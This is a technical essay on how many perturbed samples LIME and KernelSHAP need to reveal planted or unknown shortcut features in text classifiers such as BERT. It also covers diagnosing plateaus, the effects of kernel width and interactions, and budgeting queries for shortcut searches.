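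All the published figures come from one trained model per case and one run of each method. The gain from 100 to 1,000 samples is too consistent to be chance, but a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in any one row could easily change with a new seed. The study also covers only English text and binary classification.

The planted shortcuts are probably easier to find than most real ones, because an invented token that always predicts the label has no other meaning and no counterexamples. A real spurious feature, such as a director's name, may shift the prediction only slightly, alongside many legitimate words that also affect it. Finding it could take many more samples, so the plateau at around 1,000 samples isn't a general rule.

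As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of this comparison of sample sizes on newer language models. The closest study, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025), planted actors' names in two-sentence film reviews and trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, to classify the reviews. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative reviews. The study then tested whether a method's scores could distinguish the planted name from a random name in the same position.

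LIME separated the two kinds of name about as well as Eshuijs and colleagues' own method, which uses the model's attention heads. But the gap between LIME's scores for the two kinds was smaller relative to their spread, so it would be harder to choose a cutoff without already knowing which names were which. The team did not vary N, the number of perturbed samples, which they give as 3,000 in the main text and 1,000 in the appendix.

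They trained separate models with four pairs of actors and several shortcut frequencies. When 0.1% of the training reviews contained a shortcut, naming the "good" actor in a negative review lowered accuracy by about 15 points for two of the pairs and by less than one point for the other two. The same planting method can therefore produce a strong shortcut in one model and almost none in another. At 1%, all four models misclassified more than 90% of the negative reviews that named the good actor.

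In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested six models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on prompts in which only one example revealed the correct rule. Of the gradient methods, the gradient norm was usually best at identifying that example, but its accuracy varied widely between tasks, and gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. The gradient norm's near-perfect results on BERT may therefore not carry over to larger models. Ye and colleagues left LIME and SHAP to future work.

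The same study shows what can go wrong without a check like the 50% test. Removing each example in turn was generally the most accurate method, but on one task it placed the decisive example in the top two only 58% of the time. The smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, had a default rule for that task. Without the decisive example, it answered 98% of questions correctly when the default was right and 0.5% when it was wrong. When the default was right, the example made almost no difference to the answer, so removing it didn't show that it was the decisive one.

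*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) had already looked for shortcut words in prompts by masking tokens and measuring the change in performance. The paper calls the approach promising, but masking tokens one by one involves no choice of N, the number of perturbed samples.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested features inside GPT-2 Small instead of words. When they inserted a sentiment signal into a text, attribution scores detected it with an AUROC of 0.792 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they deleted one, the AUROC was 0.520. LIME explanations of text have a similar limitation. They give no score to a word that isn't there, so a different test is needed to detect a model's reliance on a word's absence.

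### Running the test on another model

The test requires retraining, so someone with only query access has to run it on a substitute model, and the results may not transfer. The planted shortcut should resemble the suspected one in form and strength. If the suspected shortcut is a hospital name, a rare name that usually predicts the label is a better test than an invented token that always does. It helps to plant the shortcut at two frequencies, such as 20% and 1%, and to train at least three models at each. Models that fail the accuracy check should be left out of the scoring because they may not have learned the shortcut.

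If a shortcut predicts the label only most of the time, accuracy will no longer be near 100%. A better check is how often adding the shortcut to a text changes the model's prediction, compared with adding a neutral word.

A reasonable grid of sample sizes is 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, with five seeds for each of several hundred inputs. For LIME, one run of 16,000 samples can supply the whole grid if the software stores the masks and predictions, then fits a surrogate to the first 250, the first 1,000 and so on. With 500 inputs and five seeds, this takes 40 million queries. Stopping at 4,000 samples takes 10 million, so it makes sense to continue to 16,000 only if precision is still rising. KernelSHAP needs a separate run at each size, because the SHAP package uses the number of samples to decide which masks to try in full.

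Experimenters should fix the plateau criterion before seeing the results, or they may be tempted to stop wherever the curve looks flat. One workable rule is that N is large enough when quadrupling it would raise precision by less than 0.02, with 95% confidence. They can check this by subtracting each input's precision at N from its precision at 4N and calculating a confidence interval for the average difference.

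Suppose there are 500 inputs with a two-token shortcut, and one of the shortcut tokens enters or leaves the top two in 10% of them. Precision changes by 0.5 on each of those inputs, which gives an interval of about ±0.014 around the average gain. An average gain of 0.005 would pass, because the true gain is then very probably below 0.019, but a gain of 0.012 would not, because the interval extends to 0.026. Using more inputs, or first averaging each input's precision over the five seeds, would narrow the interval.

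The rule should apply to each type of shortcut separately. Between 1,000 and 3,000 samples, the BERT average in the first table rose by only 0.012, but the ordered pair on Toxicity gained 0.03. The results should also include mean rank and the share of inputs in which every shortcut token reached the top k. If precision levels off at 0.6, more samples no longer help, but the explanation still isn't good enough to rule out a shortcut.

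The model trained on the original data is a control. It never learned the shortcut, so the planted tokens should not rank highly when LIME explains its predictions on the same texts. If they do, they may be ranking highly just because they are unusual, and the precision measured on the model trained with the shortcut is partly an artefact.

Looking at a few dozen texts in which LIME missed a planted token can show whether the token scored near zero or strongly negative, which the average precision does not reveal. The Learning Interpretability Tool can be used for this, and its tutorial *Salience Maps for Text* demonstrates LIME, the gradient norm, integrated gradients and gradient times input side by side on a text classifier. Google also uses the gradient norm in a tutorial on applying the tool to models that generate text, and describes the method as simple and efficient.

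## Diagnosing why more samples no longer help

If quadrupling N no longer raises precision, the remaining error comes mainly from the explanation LIME converges to as N grows, or from how the test measures precision. The remedy depends on which of these is the source, and several of the checks for finding out need few or no new queries.

### Plateaus in other data

Tan (2023), a different Tan from the GLIME study, found a similar curve for images in *The Generalizability of Explanations*. Tan used LIME to explain a classifier of handwritten digits, with each image divided into 50 superpixels, and then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to predict LIME's explanation from the image alone. An explanation that depends on chance is hard to predict. The learnability score in the table is the average of two correlations between predicted and actual explanations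 and the overlap of their top 25% of pixels. The class contrast measures how much more alike the predicted explanations are for images of the same digit than for images of different digits.

| N | Learnability | Class contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.316 |
| 30 | 0.341 | 0.877 |
| 50 | 0.425 | 1.017 |
| 100 | 0.498 | 1.000 |
| 500 | 0.553 | 0.973 |

Most of the rise in learnability came at sample sizes up to 50, where the surrogate has more unknowns (50 weights and an intercept) than samples. Increasing the sample size from 100 to 500 raised learnability by only 0.055. The class contrast peaked at N = 50, so someone who relied on it would have stopped earlier than someone who relied on learnability.

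Neither measure shows whether the explanations are correct. Plain gradients had a learnability of 0.622, higher than LIME's, but a class contrast of only 0.389. Tan takes the low contrast as a sign that the gradient maps were very similar for every digit. The study therefore supports the shape of the curve, but its sample sizes do not apply to finding shortcuts.

A study of loan decisions shows how the measure itself can mislead. In *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020) wrote an equation that accepts or rejects applicants based on their job, credit score and debt. They trained a neural network that classified all 54 applications correctly, then ran LIME 100 times at each of three sample sizes. The last row of the table gives the expected score for a random order of the three features.

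| N | Closeness to reference weights | Second feature correct | Whole order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Random order | – | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Amiri and colleagues dismissed LIME's best score, at N = 5 samples, as an artifact of their reference weights. The equation was known but not linear, so it did not supply a single correct set of weights. They instead obtained reference weights by fitting LIME's type of regression to the N real applications most similar to the one being explained, so the reference changed with N. With only five applications, between a third and a half of the reference weights were zero, compared with about 5% of LIME's. A weight that could be positive or negative tends to be closer to zero than to another such weight, so these zeros made the closeness score too high.

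Even without them, 50 samples were not consistently better than 25, and the order was about as accurate as guessing. Amiri and colleagues suggest that LIME had no information about which values each feature could take, so it queried the network on applications that could not exist. That is plausible, but they did not rerun LIME with only the allowed values. Before looking for the cause of a plateau, it helps to compare the score with its chance level and check that the reference stays the same as N changes.

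### Rules that need two words

A linear surrogate gives each word one weight, so it can misrepresent a rule that depends on two words together. If a coin flip decides whether to keep each word and all samples have equal weight, a word's weight approaches the average output with the word minus the average output without it as the number of samples grows. Suppose a text contains the words a and b, and the model's output depends only on those two words.

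| Words left in the perturbed sample | Output if the rule needs both | Output under exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 |
| a only | 0 | 0 |
| b only | 0 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 1 |
| **Limit weight of each word** | **0.5** | **0** |
| **Surrogate R²** | **0.67** | **0** |

If the rule needs both words, the average output is 0.5 when a is present and 0 when it is absent, so a and b each get a weight of 0.5. Under an exclusive-or rule, one class applies when exactly one of the words is present, and the other applies otherwise. The table shows the probability of the class predicted for the full text. That probability averages 0.5 whether a is present or absent, so both weights are 0. More samples only bring the estimates closer to 0.

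KernelSHAP also gives both words a value of 0 under exclusive-or. Adding a to an empty text lowers the output by 1, adding it to a text that contains b raises the output by 1, and the Shapley value is the average of these two changes. The problem doesn't occur in texts that contain only one of the words, because the other word never appears in a perturbed sample. LIME then gives the word that is present its full effect, a weight of 1 or −1 depending on the class.

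LIME's text version does not use coin-flip masks or weight samples equally, so its limits differ somewhat. A formula from Mardaoui and Garreau gives the weight LIME assigns each word when a rule requires several words to be present. In a long text with a very wide kernel, each word of a required pair still gets 0.5. At the default width, each gets about 0.63 because samples close to the full text count for more. The same formula gives each exclusive-or word about 0.26 at the default width, so the pair is visible in text. For an image with 72 superpixels, the corresponding weight is only about 0.02.

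The rest of the text can hide a pair too. Suppose the other words alone give the predicted class a score of b (now a number, no longer the word), and the pair raises it to 1. With coin-flip masks, each word of the pair then gets

weight = (1 − b) / 2

If b is 0.9, each shortcut word gets a weight of 0.05, and any legitimate word with a larger weight will outrank it at every N. This low rank is reasonable because deleting the shortcut from the full text would only lower the score from 1 to 0.9. The remedy is to explain inputs in which the shortcut and the rest of the text favour different classes.

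The formula assumes that the other words contribute the same amount in every perturbed sample. But LIME removes some of them, which leaves more for the pair to contribute. Mardaoui and Garreau studied a model that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In a review with all three words, removing "about" doesn't change the output, because "food" is enough to make it 1. At the default width, their formula gives "food" a weight of roughly 0.6 and the other two roughly 0.2 each. When they ran LIME 100 times on a review with 35 distinct words, the results matched the theory. A fallback rule can therefore appear in an explanation even when it has no effect on the full text.

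The usual sign of an interaction is a surrogate R² that stays low as N grows, while the weights become more and more precise. A low R² has other possible causes, so a suspected pair needs a direct test. Four queries are enough: the full text, the text without a, the text without b, and the text without either. The interaction is

f(full) − f(without a) − f(without b) + f(without both)

It is 0 if the two effects add up, 1 − b if the rule needs both words, and 2 for the exclusive-or rule in the table.

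Another remedy is to add a column to the regression that is 1 only when both words are present. For the rule that needs both words, the surrogate then fits exactly, with a weight of 1 on the new column and 0 on each word. This can reuse the stored masks and predictions, so it needs no new queries. Adding every pair in a 50-word text adds 1,225 columns and requires an N of several thousand. Replacing the linear surrogate with a decision tree may not help with exclusive-or, because the usual algorithm picks one word at a time, and under coin-flip masks neither word is useful by itself.

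### Weights that vanish or change sign with the kernel width

Garreau and von Luxburg showed in *Explaining the Explainer* that a poor choice of kernel width can remove an important feature from the explanation. Their model was 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that had no effect. With 10,000 samples and a width of 1, the first two features got weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second feature's weight fell to zero, although the model depended on it as strongly as on the first.

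The weight in this version of LIME reflects the difference between the feature's weighted average inside the original value's quartile and its weighted average overall. As the kernel narrows, the overall average moves from the column's mean towards the original value. If it passes through the middle of the quartile, the two averages coincide and the weight vanishes. This happens at

ν² = σ² (ξ − m) / (m − μ)

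where μ and σ are the column's mean and standard deviation, ξ is the original value and m is the midpoint of its quartile. (The result has to be positive.) In a column with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the third quartile runs from 0 to about 0.67. A value of 0.43 in that column would lose its weight at a width of about 0.53.

That width does not apply to LIME's default settings. Garreau and von Luxburg measured distances between the actual numbers, so their width is on the same scale as the data. The Python package measures distances between masks, and its default width for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With the package's weighting, the width doesn't change the weights that LIME approaches as samples increase if the model is linear. But Garreau and von Luxburg's later analysis of the default version found that these weights can still cancel out at some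 widths for other models.

Changing the width can also change a weight's sign. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted LIME's weight for the word "came" in one text and found it was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. These widths are 10 and 20 in the text package's units, so lowering the setting from its default of 25 to 10 would reverse the word's apparent effect.

An interaction between two words is enough to cause such a reversal. Suppose the model's output is 0.4 + 0.6a − ac, where a and c are 1 if the corresponding words are present and 0 otherwise. Adding word a raises the output by 0.6 when c is absent and lowers it by 0.4 when c is present. If the masks keep or remove each word independently, the limit weight of a is 0.6 − q, where q is the weighted share of samples that contain c. If each word is kept with probability 0.5 and all samples have equal weight, q is 0.5 and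 the limit weight of a is 0.1. As the kernel narrows, q approaches 1 and the limit weight approaches −0.4. Both weights are correct, but the positive one describes the model's behavior on heavily altered copies of the text, while the negative one describes its behavior on texts close to the original.

LIME draws its masks without using the kernel width, so the stored samples can be reweighted and the surrogate refitted at half and double the width without new model queries. The effective sample size needs to be checked at each width. If a suspected feature's coefficient changes sign or the feature drops out of the top k, the simplest check is to remove the feature from the full input and see how the prediction changes, since this does not depend on a kernel.

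### Quartiles that hide a threshold

Garreau and von Luxburg point out that in LIME's tabular version, the limit explanation depends only on which bins the original values fall into. It stays the same when a value moves within its bin but can change completely when the value crosses a boundary.

Suppose a model approves everyone whose income is above the 90th percentile. About 40% of the incomes that LIME draws from the top quartile lead to approval, and none from the other quartiles do. Income therefore gets a weight of about 0.4 both for an applicant at the 95th percentile, whom the model approves, and for one at the 80th, whom it rejects. A larger N would only make the two explanations more precise. Identical explanations for opposite predictions are a sign of this problem, which narrower bins or a bin boundary at the suspected threshold can fix.

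### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing words or superpixels creates inputs that the model never saw in training, so its predictions on them may not reflect how it handles ordinary inputs. In *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, Akhavan Rahnama and Boström (2019) compared perturbed copies of each of 717 test posts with the same number of similar training posts, using the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism from the original LIME paper. With 20 copies per post, a statistical test detected a difference between the perturbed and training inputs for every post. With 100 copies, it also detected a difference in the classifier's predictions for all but one post. For all 188 ImageNet photographs tested, both differences were detectable with 50 copies, the smallest number tried.

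The reported difference for ImageNet rose from 6.56 with 50 copies to 65.32 with 500, almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, so the statistic appears to grow with sample size by construction. The test also detects a given difference more easily in a larger sample. The increase therefore does not show that a larger N makes the copies less realistic. Akhavan Rahnama and Boström found that larger differences sometimes went with a poorer match between the surrogate's output and the model's, but they did not test whether LIME ranked the wrong words first.

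In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT, to predict from discharge summaries whether a patient with kidney stones had a long hospital stay. They then wrote a short, realistic note about an invented patient and used LIME to make 500 perturbed copies. The model gave 86 of the copies a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including some that were close to nonsense.

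These scores show that the model can be confident about broken text, but not that the explanation was wrong. If the intact note also scored highly, the copies may simply have kept the words that mattered, but the team does not give that score. In another test, on 20 real summaries, removing LIME's top one or two words lowered the model's confidence sharply, and much more than removing random words did. LIME still found some influential words, then, despite the unrealistic copies.

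Miok and colleagues also found that LIME's top ten features often included function words, numbers and underscores, and that filtering these out made medical terms stand out better. But such a filter could hide shortcuts. The hospital database they used replaces personal details with underscores, and a model could learn to rely on the number of underscores. In the newsgroup example, the words that exposed the shortcut were "Posting", "Host" and "Re".

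### How far realistic replacements help

One remedy is *LIME-LLM*, in which a large language model replaces the masked words with fluent substitutes and leaves the other words unchanged. The model tries to preserve the predicted label in half of the 20 samples and to change it in the other half. The table gives ROC-AUC on 50 texts from each dataset. LLiMe is an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the text freely.

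| Method | SST-2 (sentiment) | HateXplain (toxicity) | CoLA (grammar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME with gaps filled by a language model | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

The new method beat LIME by 34%, 87% and 135%, but on two of the datasets LIME scored below 0.5, which is worse than a random ranking. The largest gain, on CoLA, is the least convincing. Reversing LIME's ranking there would give 0.745, well above the new method's 0.598. LIME's scores on CoLA therefore contained information but ranked the features in the wrong order, perhaps because of how the evaluation handled negative weights.

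The comparison also does not isolate the effect of realistic text, because the new method differs from LIME in its choice of masks, its replacements and its kernel. When the team used a kernel based only on shared words, the new method scored 0.655, 0.611 and 0.622, so the kernel does not account for most of the gain. They did not test the same masks with the words deleted instead of replaced. Partition SHAP also removes words without rewriting the text, yet it scored far higher than LIME on CoLA, so broken text alone cannot explain LIME's result. Fluent text is also not enough to outperform LIME, since LLiMe did worse than LIME on SST-2.

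The paper gives LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, but the default for text is 25. If the baseline used 0.75 for text, then for a text of about 20 words, hardly any copy missing more than one word would have had a meaningful weight.

For finding shortcuts, the bigger concern is that *LIME-LLM* measures agreement with words that people marked as important. A faithful explanation of a model that relies on a spurious word should score badly on this measure. The method also tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. This makes agreement with people more likely, but it means the method may rarely mask a spurious word such as a hospital's name.

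A language model can also put the clue back in another form. The team noticed that their model tended to replace "terrible" with "poor", so their prompt forbids synonyms for important words when the aim is to change the label. But nobody can write that instruction for a shortcut they have not found yet. The method is also slow, taking about 58 minutes for 150 explanations, or 23 seconds each.

If a particular feature is already under suspicion, a simpler test is to swap only that feature for plausible alternatives. For a hospital's name, one could substitute the names of 20 or 30 other hospitals and record how much the prediction changes. If no feature is under suspicion, running LIME with two or three different replacements shows how much the ranking depends on them. If each replacement gives a stable ranking but the rankings disagree, the choice of replacement affects the ranking more than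 N does.

### Deciding what to change

When precision is low, the first step is to compare the top k features across runs with different seeds. If the runs disagree, a larger N is the natural remedy. If they agree, a larger N will reproduce the same mistake, and the masking method, kernel width, surrogate or explainer needs to change instead.

| Runs with different seeds | Precision | Further sign | Likely cause | What to do |
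|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | Low | Agreement improves with N | Sampling error | Use more samples |
| Disagree | Low | Agreement does not improve with N | Very narrow kernel, or near-ties | Check the effective sample size, then widen the kernel or report the ties |
| Disagree | High | Only other features change places | Near-ties that do not affect the shortcut | Keep the current N |
| Agree | High | None | None | Stop |
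| Agree | Low | Removing the shortcut barely changes the prediction | The rest of the input is enough | Explain inputs where the two conflict |
| Agree | Low | Surrogate R² stays low | Interaction | Test pairs directly, or add pairs to the surrogate |
| Agree | Low | Ranking changes with kernel width | Kernel width | Compare several widths, and remove the feature from the full input |
| Agree | Low | Ranking changes with the replacement | Unrealistic inputs | Use more realistic replacements |
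| Agree | Low | None of these | Unknown | Try another explainer, such as the gradient norm |

More than one cause may apply, so it helps to change one setting at a time. The kernel width and surrogate come first because an analyst can test them on stored samples, whereas changing the masking method or explainer requires new queries. Keeping the best of many settings inflates precision by chance. To avoid this, the analyst can choose the settings on half of the inputs and measure precision on the other half.

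### What caused the plateaus in the planted-shortcut test

Bastings and colleagues do not establish why LIME's precision levelled off in their experiment. They varied the sample size and the replacement token, but the published comparison does not separate the effects of the kernel width and the linear surrogate.

Agreement between the shortcut and the rest of the text was probably not the main cause, since shortcuts that contradicted the original label gave similar precision in their experiments. For BERT's token-in-context shortcut, the choice of replacement mattered on SST2 but hardly at all on Toxicity. This suggests that the problem on Toxicity either has a different cause or is common to all three replacements.

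The interaction arithmetic does not fully explain the plateaus either. In a text that contains both tokens, each two-token shortcut works like a rule that needs both, so removing either one returns the prediction to what the other words suggest. If the model followed that rule exactly, the two tokens would get equal weights of around 0.5 or more whenever the other words favoured the opposite class, and both should rank near the top. Instead, LIME often ranked one token first and the other far down the list. The model may not follow the planted rule when the text is heavily masked.

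Rerunning part of the experiment could show why more samples no longer help. For each text where LIME missed a token, querying the model with all four combinations of the two tokens present or absent would show whether it follows the rule when the rest of the text is intact. If it does, repeating the four queries on heavily masked copies would test whether unrealistic inputs are the likely cause, since the model would then depart from the rule. If the model follows the rule there too, refitting the stored samples with a different kernel width, and then with a column for the token pair, would show whether the problem is the weighting or the surrogate.

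## Searching for unknown shortcuts within a query budget

Someone auditing a classifier usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for, so they can't calculate precision@k. They also have a limited number of model queries, and every input they explain uses N of them, so they have to choose between explaining a few inputs accurately and many inputs roughly.

### Dividing 300,000 queries

Suppose the budget is 300,000 queries and the model has learned a two-word shortcut that occurs in 2% of inputs. The table compares three ways to use these queries, based on the precision Bastings and colleagues measured for LIME on BERT's ordered-pair shortcut in IMDB reviews.

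| Inputs explained | N | Expected inputs with the shortcut | Precision@2 | Expected shortcut words in the top two, all inputs | Chance that a given shortcut word reaches the top two at least three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 2 | 0.71 | 3 | 17% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 6 | 0.70 | 8 | 79% |
| 3,000 | 100 | 60 | 0.44 | 53 | over 99% |

With only 100 inputs, there is a 13% chance that none contains the shortcut, in which case no value of N can reveal it. Explaining 3,000 inputs with 100 samples each gives much worse individual explanations but nearly 19 times as many detections of the shortcut.

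A single sighting is not much use, because a word that reaches the top two once looks like hundreds of others. For a 95% chance that a given shortcut word gets there at least three times, the search needs about

queries ≈ 6.3 · N / (q · p)

where q is the share of inputs that contain the shortcut and p is the precision at that N. In this example, that comes to about 72,000 queries at N = 100, 450,000 at N = 1,000 and 1.3 million at N = 3,000. The best N for a search is therefore the one with the lowest N/p, which can be far below the plateau. Going from 100 to 1,000 samples multiplied the cost of each explanation by ten and precision by only 1.6.

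By the same formula, finding a shortcut that occurs in 0.1% of inputs takes about 1.4 million queries even at N = 100, more than the budget of 300,000. Long texts make the problem worse because they can need many more samples each. The pathology-report team needed 50,000 per report, so the budget would cover only six reports. With KernelSHAP and 100 background rows, each mask takes 100 model evaluations, so the budget covers only 3,000 masks in total.

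### Pooling rankings over inputs

Pooling the explanations, by counting how often each word reaches the top k across all the inputs, reveals patterns that are hard to notice when reading 3,000 noisy explanations one by one. A shortcut raises the same words each time, so they stand out from the words raised by sampling error, which differ between inputs.

The number of times a word reaches the top two should be divided by the number of reviews that contain it, because common words get there more often by chance. If a review has 200 distinct words and chance decides the ranking, each word has a 1% chance of reaching the top two. A word like "the", which occurs in nearly all 3,000 reviews, would get there about 30 times even if the model ignored it. Each of the two shortcut words would get there about 26 times, so "the" would rank above them. After the division, the rate is 1% for "the" and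 44% for each shortcut word.

Rare words need a minimum count as well as a high rate, since a word that occurs once and ranks first has a rate of 100%. An ignored word that occurs in 60 reviews would reach the top two 0.6 times on average. Among 10,000 such words, about four would reach it at least five times by chance, but practically none would reach it eight times. Another safeguard is to split the inputs in half, pick candidates from one half and keep only those that recur in the other.

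Averaging the scores is an alternative that can pick up weaker shortcuts. Let B be the total number of queries. The search explains B/N inputs, and qB/N of them contain the word. For text, one score has a standard error of about 2.9s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the surrogate's residuals. Averaging over qB/N inputs gives

standard error of the average ≈ 2.9s / √(qB)

Because N cancels out, the standard error is the same however the budget is divided. With s = 0.3, q = 2% and B = 300,000, it is about 0.011, so a word with a weight of 0.05 would stand out clearly. In a single explanation with 1,000 samples, the standard error would be about 0.03.

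The cancellation, like the standard-error rule, only works when N is well above the number of features, d. A word's true weight also varies from one input to the next, and only more inputs can average that out. So when averaging, it makes sense to set N at two to five times d and use the rest of the query budget for more inputs.

Averages can also hide a shortcut whose effect changes direction. For example, each word of an ordered pair supports class 0 in some texts and class 1 in others. If the scores always refer to class 1, the average for each word is close to zero. Counting how often a word ranks in the top k by absolute score avoids this.

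### When pooling fails

Pooling depends on the same word recurring, but a model can learn a shortcut with varied wording. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted shortcuts of both kinds in text datasets and fine-tuned BERT on them. On emotion-labelled texts, accuracy was about 91% when the shortcut had the same association with the labels in the test data as in the training data. When they reversed the association, accuracy fell to 20% for the single word "honestly", 50% for a set of 15 phrases with similar meanings, and 34% for names of countries and cities. The test used countries and cities that were absent from the training data, so BERT had learned something about the category instead of memorising names.

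In the budget example, 15 phrases sharing the 60 inputs would occur four times each and reach the top two less than twice each. If 150 country names shared them, most would not occur at all. Grouping words before counting can help, for instance by treating all place names or all personal names as one feature. But the analyst has to guess the right grouping, and some shortcuts, such as writing style, have no words to group. Zhou, Tang and colleagues also linked ratings to style by having a language model rewrite Yelp reviews in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway. Reversing that link lowered BERT's accuracy from 60% to 33%.

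Words that legitimately affect the prediction also recur, and they can fill the top of the pooled list. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found a similar problem in *UNMASK* when they looked for words associated with the labels in a dataset of online comments. The ten single words with the strongest statistics were all insults, which are a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. None named the eight demographic groups that the dataset tracks, although mentions of such groups are a well-known shortcut. More flexible patterns, which a language model wrote as short pieces of code, recovered six of the eight. These statistics came from the data and not from LIME scores, but legitimate words can also crowd out shortcuts in a pooled ranking, so it is worth setting aside the words that obviously belong to the task and reading further down the list.

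Systematic errors are harder to notice. If replacing a comma with the unknown-word token disturbs the model in every text, commas will always rank highly, and explaining more inputs will only make the result look more certain. Repeating part of the search with a different replacement can reveal the error.

The inputs also have to contain the shortcut. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), an image classifier learned to rely on an artificial patch and often mistook sheep for cows when the patch was missing. Grad-CAM, a heatmap method, could not reveal the patch in those images because it wasn't there, and LIME has the same limitation. Ordinary test data are usually suitable for a search. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), they often contain the same spurious correlations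 as the training data, so accuracy stays high. For the same reason, they are unsuitable for measuring robustness.

### Separating a shortcut from other words

A search also needs a cutoff for which scores are high enough to investigate. The experiment with actors' names by Eshuijs and colleagues shows why a cutoff is hard to choose. It covered LIME, integrated gradients and the team's own method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which finds the attention heads that push the model towards one label and traces their output back to individual words.

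LIME matched HTA on AUROC, and both did better than integrated gradients, but HTA generally had a higher Cohen's d. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut name scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Cohen's d is the difference between the average scores of shortcut and ordinary names, divided by the typical standard deviation of the two groups.

This is possible because AUROC approaches its maximum once the two groups hardly overlap. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a Cohen's d of 3 gives an AUROC of 0.98, and a d of 5 gives practically 1.00. The best cutoff would produce few mistakes in either case, but a much wider range of cutoffs works well when d is 5. Cohen's d is therefore the more relevant measure in a search for unknown shortcuts, where the cutoff is always a guess.

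HTA needs only one forward pass per text, but it requires access to the model's internals. Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same shortcuts, which may have given it an advantage. They acknowledge that in other cases it might score a full stop highly only because the model stores information about the whole sentence there.

In reviews without planted names, LIME and HTA each found 29 common sentiment words among the five highest-scoring words per text, compared with 16 for integrated gradients. But in a negative review that ended with the rating "4/10", HTA scored "10" highest, while LIME scored "vampire" highest and gave the rating very little weight. Explicit ratings are a known shortcut in film reviews, so a second method is useful in cases like this.

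### From reliance to spuriousness

A high rank in a LIME explanation is evidence that the model relies on a word, but it doesn't show that the word is spurious. For example, "terrible" should rank highly in a negative review. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) defines a spurious correlation as one where the model relies on a feature that rarely occurs with the class in unbiased data. LIME provides evidence only about whether the model relies on the feature.

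A replacement test, like the hospital-name swap suggested above, can measure a model's reliance on a suspected word by how much accuracy changes when the word is replaced. A plain text search finds every input containing the word without querying the model. It also helps to insert the word into texts with the opposite label, where relying on it would cause errors. Eshuijs and colleagues did this with their actors, in models for which 0.3% of the training reviews contained a shortcut. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the "bad" actor, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "good" one. Even an inconsistent shortcut can have an effect. In models trained with a lower shortcut frequency of 0.1%, accuracy still fell by 4 points when a fifth of the reviews naming an actor had the opposite label.

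Testing 500 texts takes 1,000 queries, far fewer than the search takes. If the swap turns 10% of the predictions from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 8 points, with a 95% interval of about ±3 points.

A sensible plan for the 300,000 queries might therefore be:

1. Spend 200,000 on 2,000 inputs at N = 100. About 40 of them should contain the shortcut, and each of its words should reach the top two about 18 times.
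2. Spend 10,000 on replacement tests for the ten most suspicious words.
3. Spend the remaining 90,000 on 30 inputs that contain a confirmed word, at N = 3,000, to see whether a second word regularly ranks beside it.

Ravuru and Srivastava use a screening test that needs even fewer queries, just one per labelled text, and no perturbed samples. It takes texts that contain a suspected pattern but whose correct label is not the one associated with it, and checks whether the model predicts the associated label more often on them than on texts without the pattern. Patterns that pass go on to a stricter test, in which one language model edits the text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another checks the edit.

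They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Of ten patterns that were strongly associated with a label in the training data, the test confirmed that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on one pattern that raised the odds of its label about tenfold. A strong correlation in the data is therefore not enough to show that a model relies on the pattern, and a result for one model may not apply to another trained on the same data.

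On film reviews, the edits barely changed BERT's predictions for any of the 13 word patterns tested, even though a sentiment classifier must rely on sentiment words. An edit that preserves the label removes a particular word but keeps the opinion, while LIME removes both. Comparing the two can help separate a legitimate feature from a spurious one. If deleting a word changes the prediction but rewording the text doesn't, the model is probably responding to the meaning.

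This comparison has limits. The film-review result comes from one training run per dataset. In a check of 100 edits, six changed the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava also removed patterns together when they occurred in the same text, so the measured effect may overstate the effect of each pattern alone.

Someone who knows the field still has to judge whether a feature belongs to the task. A hospital's name has no bearing on a patient's bone age, but it might legitimately help predict how long the patient will wait for treatment.

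### Whether people notice an unknown shortcut

The best-known study of this question had discouraging results. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three signals in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. A model counted as spurious if adding the signal to images of other classes changed its prediction to the planted class more than 85% of the time. It counted as normal only if this happened less than 10% of the time.

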